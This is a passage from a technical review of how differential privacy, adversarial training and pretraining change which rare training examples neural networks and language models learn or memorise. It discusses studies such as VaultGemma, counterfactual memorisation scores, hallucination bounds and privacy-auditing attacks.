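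Some evidence that private training changes the order of difficulty comes from the serif 1s in MNIST, which ordinary networks learn easily and private ones do not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe DP-SGD as amplifying a model's bias towards the most common parts of the data, which can reorder examples. Suppose that ordinary networks trained on ten serif 1s classify another one correctly 95% of the time, and classify a certain blurred 7 correctly 60% of the time from features it shares with thousands of other digits. At ε = 0.1, group privacy limits a private network to 27% accuracy on the serif 1 if the other digits give no clue to its label. The private network can learn the common features almost as well and might still get the 7 right half the time, which would make the serif 1 the harder of the two. Such reordering should be common wherever a group is small but distinctive, because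 an ordinary network can learn the group from a few examples while a private network needs many.

Igamberdiev and Habernal (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, asked whether the same examples are hard with and without privacy. They trained networks to classify documents linked in a graph, such as research papers that cite one another or Reddit posts with the same commenters. They then counted how many of the documents that an ordinary network got wrong a private network also got wrong, at several noise levels.

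The answer depended on the dataset. On Reddit, the private networks failed on the same posts at every noise level. On PubMed, a set of medical papers, their errors became more random as the noise increased. On Cora, a set of computer science papers, they got just over 70% of the hard cases wrong at every noise level.

That 70% is not far above what chance would produce. At ε = 2 the private network had an F1 score of 0.39 on Cora, against 0.77 for the ordinary one. F1 should be close to accuracy here, so the private network was wrong on roughly 61% of all the papers, and errors scattered at random would have hit about 61% of the hard cases. The count also includes only the ordinary network's errors, so it leaves out documents that were easy for the ordinary network and became hard under privacy, which are the ones that matter for the long-tail theory. These runs also treated each whole graph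 as a single training example, which requires far more noise than protecting one document.

When Igamberdiev and Habernal trained an ordinary network on less data, its errors overlapped less with the original hard cases on most of the data sets. On Cora, the overlap fell from 85% with 90% of the data to 74% with 10%. Adding privacy noise mostly left the overlap unchanged. Private training is therefore not simply equivalent to training on less data, and more data may not undo its effects.

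None of these studies settles whether private training changes the difficulty ranking of rare examples. A decisive study would use the subset method on private networks, so that every image had one C-score from ordinary training and another from private training. It would also need to compare two sets of ordinary networks, one weakened until it was no more accurate than the private networks, because Kwok and colleagues' results show that rankings shift even with changes much smaller than private training.

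### Predictions that depend on the noise

The evidence is firmer that privacy makes some outcomes a matter of chance. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, kept the training data fixed and retrained with nothing changed except the privacy noise. For a yes-or-no decision, let *p<sub>x</sub>* be the share of trained models that say yes to input *x*. They measured disagreement as

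$$\mu(x)=4\,p_x(1-p_x)$$

which is 0 if all models give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly.

They trained 5,000 models at each privacy level on several medical and financial data sets. The models were logistic regressions, which have a single best solution without privacy, so all the disagreement came from the noise. One record in a mammography data set describes a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5 the disagreement was about 55%, meaning roughly 84% of the models classified the tumour correctly. At ε = 0.5, 58% called it malignant and 42% called it benign, which is only slightly better than chance.

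Kulynych and colleagues worked out the simplest case exactly. Train a logistic regression without privacy, then add Gaussian noise of size σ to its weights θ. The probability of a yes is

$$p_x=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}x}{\lVert x\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The fraction measures how far the input lies from the decision boundary, in units of the noise. If all inputs have length 1, an input at distance 0.2 gets the same answer from 98% of models when σ = 0.1, but from only 69% when σ = 0.4. An input at distance 1 still gets the same answer from 99% of them.

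Since Φ is increasing, a larger σ pulls every probability towards one half without changing the order of the examples. In this case, private training preserves the average ranking but adds randomness to individual predictions. The preserved ranking doesn't help a patient, who gets a prediction from only one model. DP-SGD may not preserve this ranking, because its clipping and noise act at every step and change what the network learns.

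Kulynych and colleagues tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, training 50 networks at each privacy level, with ε between about 2 and 7. The networks' predictions had fairly low disagreement on average, but disagreement reached 100% on some test images. Lower accuracy does not fully explain the effect. On synthetic data, models within one percentage point of the best accuracy could have 80% disagreement on some inputs. The effect also varied by age. In a survey of contraceptive use, predictions for women aged 16 to 30 depended more on the noise added in training than those for women between 30 and 40.

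Kwok and colleagues found that ordinary networks also differ from run to run, mostly on hard images. Training with privacy protection increases this variation. A memorisation score or C-score near one half can describe an image that half of all networks classify correctly. Averaging over seeds gives that image a stable difficulty score, even though each network classifies it either correctly or incorrectly.

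### The same ε, different outcomes

So far "private training" has meant one procedure at each ε, but many combinations of settings give the same guarantee. Hu, Wu and colleagues (*Empirical Privacy Variance*, 2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise so that every combination had the same ε. They kept only models that improved at least 90% as much from training as the best one.

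In one experiment, the training data were profiles of invented authors, and each author's genre was the secret. At ε = 8, the models in one set, each with 7 billion parameters, revealed anywhere from almost none of the genres to more than 80% of them. The training settings mattered much more than the random seed, and the spread grew with model size, the amount of data and ε. The privacy budget limits how much a network can memorise, but how much it does memorise depends on choices that researchers seldom report as part of the guarantee. Describing an example as "hard at ε = 8" is therefore incomplete without the training settings.

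How the privacy budget is divided among examples also matters. Standard DP-SGD sets the same limit on privacy loss for every example, while *Have it your way* (2023) describes versions in which each example has its own. On MNIST, hand-tuning the budget of each digit class reduced the gap between the most and least accurate classes to 0.39 percentage points with one method and 0.88 with another. Which classes lose the most accuracy under privacy is therefore partly a result of giving them all the same limit. However, the harder classes need larger budgets, which weakens their privacy protection, and the individual accounting study had found that their protection was already the weakest.

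### Rare in private data, familiar from public data

Training can also start from a network that has already learned from public data, which changes how difficult an example is without changing the private data or ε. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained large networks on public photographs without privacy, then continued training them with DP-SGD on the private task. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, the network reached an AUC of 89.2% at ε = 8, against 90.0% when training continued without privacy. On MIMIC-CXR, a second set of X-rays, the AUCs were 79.5% and 81.1%.

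The X-ray results are the persuasive evidence, because the network had been trained on 14 million photographs of ordinary things. The features it had learned for edges, textures and shapes were still useful for X-rays. A network that starts with better features needs to memorise fewer labels, so the cap on memorisation harms its performance less.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) reports that when some public data come from the same source as the private data, pretraining on them improves accuracy far more than any other use of them. All the other techniques together added 2.8%. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) compared four data sets at increasing distances from the starting network's pretraining data. With 100 images per class, the gap between ordinary and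 private training grew with this distance, from smallest on CIFAR-10 to largest on SVHN's house numbers. Ordinary networks fitted nearly all their training images at every data set size, while under strict privacy training accuracy was much lower and close to test accuracy.

It is unclear whether this helps rare examples, because no one in these studies measured accuracy on singletons. Berrada and colleagues compared private and ordinary networks on patient groups defined by age, sex and race together, and found that the private ones did not have systematically larger gaps. The differences varied more for small groups but centred on zero. This improves on Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results. But a group of elderly women may include thousands of unremarkable X-rays, so poor accuracy on a patient with an odd presentation of a rare disease would barely affect its average.

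Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, doubt that the standard benchmarks show much about sensitive data, which public web pages may represent poorly. If they are right, pretraining helps least where it is most needed. It helps with a rare picture, such as one of an unusual bird, when public data contain many similar pictures, but they contain none like a private medical oddity. They also warn against calling the resulting network "private" without qualification, since nothing limits what it memorises about the people in the public data. Some of the memorisation that private training prevents may instead happen during pretraining.

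### Hard examples in adversarial training

Like private training, adversarial training changes which examples are worth learning. At each step it alters every image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains on the result. The aim is *robust accuracy*, the accuracy on new images that an attacker has altered in the same way. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then trained with and without the extremes of that ranking.

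| Images used for adversarial training | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images raised ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points. The last row shows a larger contrast. Standard training on the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% accuracy, almost the same as on the easiest, while adversarial training on them gave a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. Standard training could therefore use information in those images that adversarial training could not.

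Lee and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, where the size of an example's gradient depends on one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. This factor is 0.38 for a hard example with a margin of 0.5 and 0.018 for an easy one with a margin of 4. An attack that reduces each margin by 0.3 raises the factors to 0.45 and 0.024, a much larger increase for the hard example. The examples stay in the same order but the gap between them widens, as when private training only raises the threshold for learning an example.

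The network then fits the hard images by memorising them. It could classify the 5,000 hardest with up to 100% accuracy under attack when they were in the training set, but with 0% accuracy when they were left out. In terms of Feldman's coupling, a natural reading is that fitting these images helps the network classify normal versions of similar new images but not attacked ones. Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy, but their model assumes that what a network memorises about a hard example fails on new data under attack, which comes close to assuming the result.

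They found that removing up to about the hardest 20% of images helped and removing more did harm, but the best cut-off depended on the strength of the attack. Their own method therefore keeps every image and softens the training labels in proportion to difficulty. In the preference-data experiments, too, the ranking was usable but the best cut-off varied.

### Choosing the tail with one algorithm and testing another

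A difficulty ranking made with one algorithm is misleading when researchers use it to judge another. Suppose two ordinary networks differ only in their random seed, and each gets a random 80% of some ambiguous pictures right. If researchers test both networks on only the pictures that the first got right, the first scores 100% and the second scores 80%. The second network seems 20 points worse on "learnable rare examples", although the two are equally good.

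Averaging over thousands of networks removes this kind of luck but leaves a bias from how the examples were selected. Feldman and Zhang chose their 888 CIFAR-100 test images because an ordinary ResNet-50 gained accuracy on them by fitting particular training images. Any other algorithm, private or not, is likely to gain less on these images because they were not selected using that algorithm. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' definition favours ordinary networks in the same way. The 2019 study instead defined uncommon submodes partly by the failure of private networks, so private training fails on them by definition.

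One useful precaution is to define rare groups without using a network, as Maini and colleagues did when they reduced the narrower classes inside CIFAR-100's broad ones to known sizes. Another is to describe the groups in a way that people can check. The serif 1s are convincing because anyone can see the serifs. For the 888 images, researchers can also compare private networks with the 45% accuracy that ordinary networks reached without the similar training images. Private networks that lose accuracy only because they cannot memorise should score about the same.

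No definition of the tail can be wholly independent of the training algorithm. Feldman's subpopulations depend on the algorithm's representation of the data, and a network with better features merges some small groups into large ones. Counting the images in a narrow class assumes that the class forms a single group in the network's representation.

### Why a shared ranking is still useful

Someone who sees difficulty as a property of the data can accept most of this without changing their view much. The difficulty of an exam question also depends on who sits the exam, but examiners still rank questions because the rankings agree from one class to the next. Difficulty scores agree similarly. One factor explains most of the variation among them, several architectures memorise broadly the same images, and different language models learn preference data in nearly the same order.

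For many purposes that is enough. A team looking for wrong labels will check the suspicious images by eye anyway and can tolerate a ranking that is off by a few thousand places. Because the scores are highly correlated, Kwok and colleagues conclude that a score that needs little compute can often replace one that needs far more, like Feldman and Zhang's.

However, the agreement is mostly among networks trained in similar ways, since nearly all the networks in these comparisons used ordinary gradient descent, without clipping, noise or adversarial attacks. Their difficulty ranking is a reasonable first guess for networks trained privately or adversarially, but it is least reliable for small, distinctive groups of examples, which ordinary networks learn easily and private networks may not learn at all.

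## Evidence from text and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs that carry one label each. The long-tail theory applies unchanged to programs that classify text, such as those that mark film reviews as positive or negative. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each next token could count as a label, but grammar and common phrases determine most of them. The best match for Feldman's unrelated points is an arbitrary fact that no other text helps to predict, such as a stranger's date of birth.

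### Film reviews and pairs of sentences

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran the first direct test of the theory on language tasks. They further trained DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, on three data sets. The first was SST-2, which has 6,920 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. They also used 10,000 examples from SNLI, which has pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, and 10,000 from Yahoo! Answers, which has questions and answers in ten topics.

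Like Feldman and Zhang, they removed the most memorised examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing random ones. But they did not estimate the scores by retraining. They used an influence function, which estimates from a single trained network how far the probability of an example's label would fall if the example counted slightly less in training:

$$\mathcal{M}(z)=-\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x;\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

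Here *z* is the example with input *x* and label *y*, θ̂ stands for the trained weights, *L* is the loss and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The rightmost factor is the example's pull on the weights. Multiplying it by *H*<sup>−1</sup> gives the shift in the weights if the example counted for less in training, and the first factor converts that shift into a change in probability. The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have. Zheng and Jiang trained only the last two of DistilBERT's six layers and its output layer, to keep the computation manageable.

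In SST-2, the examples with high memorisation scores were measurably atypical. The dataset labels the sentiment of phrases as well as sentences, and on average 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence are positive. The figure was 36% in the highest-scoring tenth of negative sentences and 15% in the lowest-scoring tenth. One high-scoring review called its film "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". In SNLI, one high-scoring pair depended on knowing that a man at a keyboard is playing the piano, and "keyboard" and "piano" occur together in only two training pairs.

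The piano pair is close to a singleton, but the film reviews may not be. When Zheng and Jiang traced the scores back to individual words, the largest contributions came from words that usually go with the opposite label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. This resembles the camel on grass, because the network relies on a rule that cheerful words signal a positive review and memorises the exceptions. A network that took the whole sentence into account might not need to memorise them.

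Removing the most memorised 30% of SST-2 lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The ratio between these drops is larger than on ImageNet, but the test set has only 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences, averaged over five retrainings. The other two data sets showed the same pattern. As with the images, the result shows that unusual examples are informative, but not whether the network had to memorise their labels. Zheng and Jiang did not search for matching pairs of training and test sentences, which provided the stronger evidence for images.

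### The same document with and without training

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended Feldman's definition to documents without labels. Their score for a document *x* is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathop{\mathbf{E}}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathop{\mathbf{E}}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

where *S* is a random subset of the training documents and *M* is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. They took about two million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. The models were small, with 112 million parameters.

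An all-capitals announcement by the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. Tables, recipes and pages in several languages also scored high, followed by news reports of particular events. Two notices about share options, which a website had generated from one template, scored under 0.04. Some of the hardest documents, such as badly formatted ones, scored low because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

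Tests of whether a model can reproduce a text rank documents in nearly the opposite order to the counterfactual score. Language models are most likely to recite passages that occur many times in their training data, whereas the counterfactual score fell as the number of near-copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39 among documents that had any. If a document has ten near-copies, a random quarter of the data that excludes the document still includes at least one copy 94% of the time, so leaving the document out changes little. The score therefore identifies rare text, which is what the long-tail theory is about.

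These scores don't show that memorisation improves a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data so that the models would fit the training documents. Memorisation grew throughout, but accuracy on new text began to fall after about five passes.

Memorised training documents can influence a model's predictions on new documents, which is some evidence that memorisation helps, but most cases involve copies. The strongest example was a Reuters story about archaeologists in a cave, which appeared in both the training and validation sets because one copy's web address began with "http" and the other's with "https". Weaker pairs were usually reports of the same event on different sites. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 had less influence than those just below, probably because many were low-quality text that resembled nothing else, which Feldman would class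 as outliers.

### Counting facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied rare text by asking what a language model will get wrong. Their argument concerns hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, about arbitrary facts.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 600 are about celebrities with many mentions each, 200 are about 100 people with two mentions each, and 200 are about people mentioned only once. To estimate how likely the next statement is to be about somebody new, we can set aside any one of the 1,000 and look at the other 999. The person it names is missing from those only if it was their single mention, which is true of 200 statements. The next statement is in almost the same position as the one set aside, so it will be about an unseen person roughly 20% of the time.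 This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

The model then generates its own birthday statements. Kalai and Vempala assume that it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. About 20% of its statements will therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in its training data. Nothing in the data indicates these dates, so 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong, and about 20% of the model's birthday statements are false.

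Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\delta-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The singleton rate *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing the shares of the real text and of the model's output that consist of answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce its loss.

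With 1,000 statements, the last term exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. With a billion statements and the same 20% singleton rate, the error is at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

The proof of the bound uses the language model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. Suppose half the statements in a test are true, half are random errors, and 20% of each half concern unseen people. The classifier can't tell which statements about those people are true, so it gets 10% of the test wrong whether it accepts or rejects them all. A model's error rate in writing statements is, by a general result, at least about twice its error rate in judging them, so here it is at least about 20%.

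The same count appears in Feldman's model. In his Zipf example, 17% of the training examples are singletons, so about 17% of new data come from unseen points. With ten classes, the best learner guesses wrong on nine-tenths of those, which gives an unavoidable error of about 15%. The birthday argument therefore concerns errors that remain even if a model memorises every singleton, while Feldman's theorem gives the additional error from failing to memorise them.

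Turing's method also estimates the additional error. The 200 statements about people mentioned twice are the ones that leave exactly one other mention of the person when set aside. So about 20% of new statements will concern people mentioned once in the training data. A model that always answers but forgets everything it saw only once would be wrong about 40% of the time instead of 20%.

A classifier in Feldman's model also has to choose a label, whereas a language model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers only a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it is not calibrated. Their bound applies to base models, before the training that teaches a model to answer questions helpfully. They attribute much of the hallucination that remains after that training to benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

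The argument does not cover every error models make. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can learn it without having seen each sum. Titles of published articles usually occur many times in the training data, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. These errors must therefore have other causes, such as limited capacity.

### A language model trained privately from scratch

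Google's VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters, trained entirely with DP-SGD, a private training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as the Gemma 2 models, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. Several short documents may share a sequence, and a long one may be split across many. The training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Suppose a model that has never seen a person's birthday would guess it with probability 1/365. If one sequence states the birthday, the guarantee keeps the probability of a correct answer below e²/365, or about 2%. The limit rises to 15% for two sequences and 99.8% for three.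 The formal guarantee therefore gives meaningful protection only to facts that appear in no more than two sequences.

In practice DP-SGD probably makes many more facts unlearnable. Thirteen trillion tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences, and training ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, so a given sequence was sampled about four times on average. Each time, it could change the gradient sum by at most the clipping bound. The noise added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.61 times that bound, so the total noise over all the steps had a standard deviation of about 194 times the bound. By a rough calculation like the earlier one for MNIST, about 50 sequences would need gradients pointing in the same direction to match the noise.

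To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations within 10% of the true text. They detected none for VaultGemma, while every non-private Gemma model reproduced some. The test measures only reproduction, and only on training text, so it does not show whether single documents changed what the model can predict.

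The loss in ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (school science, multiple choice) | about 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
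| SIQA (social situations, multiple choice) | 33% | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| TriviaQA (trivia, open answers) | near 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma did worst relative to Gemma 3 on the trivia questions, which depend most on recalling particular facts, answering only 28% as many correctly. On the multiple-choice tests, its advantage over guessing was between 39% and 80% of Gemma 3's. The long-tail theory predicts a pattern like this, but the comparison is loose because Gemma 3 was trained on different data with a newer recipe. The report also doesn't sort the trivia questions by how often their answers occur in the training data.

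### Rare facts under private training

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, came closer to testing knowledge of obscure subjects. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles on given titles, used a language model to split the results into single claims, and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics whose articles appeared after 2020, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same data but is twice the size. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 2's 49.4%.

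Many of these topics are obscure, but Ramesh and colleagues did not count how often each occurs in the training data, so it is still unknown how VaultGemma's accuracy depends on a fact's rarity. The automatic checks also agreed only moderately with human judges.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers controlled rarity by inventing facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 and ε = 6 it learned none of the facts at any frequency. The guarantee at ε = 13 would allow a model to learn a fact from a single example, so DP-SGD again limited learning far more than its privacy budget required. These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma,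 because there were only five facts at each frequency and privacy noise has a larger effect in a small training run than in one with billions of sequences.

A model that fails to learn a fact usually still gives an answer. In further tests, Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spread the model's probability over more candidate words, which makes false ones more likely. They explain this using the miscalibration term in Kalai and Vempala's bound. Miscalibration can also reduce errors if it concentrates probability on known facts, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) proposes this as a remedy. In a toy model that generated statements about who ate what and where, repeating some training facts lowered the error rate modestly, while adding privacy noise to the word counts raised it steadily.

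Average measures of quality can hide a loss of factual accuracy, because most tokens in an article are ordinary words and the facts depend on a few names and numbers. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on new science articles, the differentially private version at ε = 16 often predicted the text better on average than the non-private one, but fewer of its claims were true.

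### Measurements of large models in 2026

Training a very large model hundreds of times, with and without a document, is too expensive, so some researchers have kept the model fixed and compared texts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model's most likely continuation matched the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. A test that treats such matches as memorisation has a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

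This test measures reproduction, with a correction for predictable text. It compares one model's results on two sets of passages, whereas a memorisation score compares different models on the same text. It is a fair substitute for that score only to the extent that the two sets would be equally predictable to a model trained on neither.

Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce each 50-token passage of a novel when given the preceding 50 tokens. Their threshold was the highest probability for any passage of a later book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the text would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. In another novel, *Killer Instinct*, one passage exceeded the threshold.

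A test that checks only the most likely continuation, like the one for VaultGemma, can therefore miss most of what a model has memorised. The choice of test also helps explain why published estimates vary so much. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and lists duplication among the causes. The books a model can recite are thus a poor guide to what it does with text it saw once.

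Privacy auditors get closer to the with-and-without comparison by planting examples in the training data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated 6,000 passages with a language model, added a random half to a collection of company emails and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the result. Because the added passages were chosen at random, the average difference between the two halves estimates the effect of training on a passage, much as an average memorisation score does.

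Researchers ran two attacks on a fine-tuned language model. One guessed whether a passage had been in the training data from how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. The other gave the model 50 tokens and asked for the next 10. The first worked best on the strangest passages, which were close to gibberish. The second worked best on moderately unusual ones, because a model rarely produces gibberish even after learning it. Completely random token sequences were harder to detect than the strangest passages unless the training data repeated them 30 times, presumably because the model had not fitted them with fewer repetitions.
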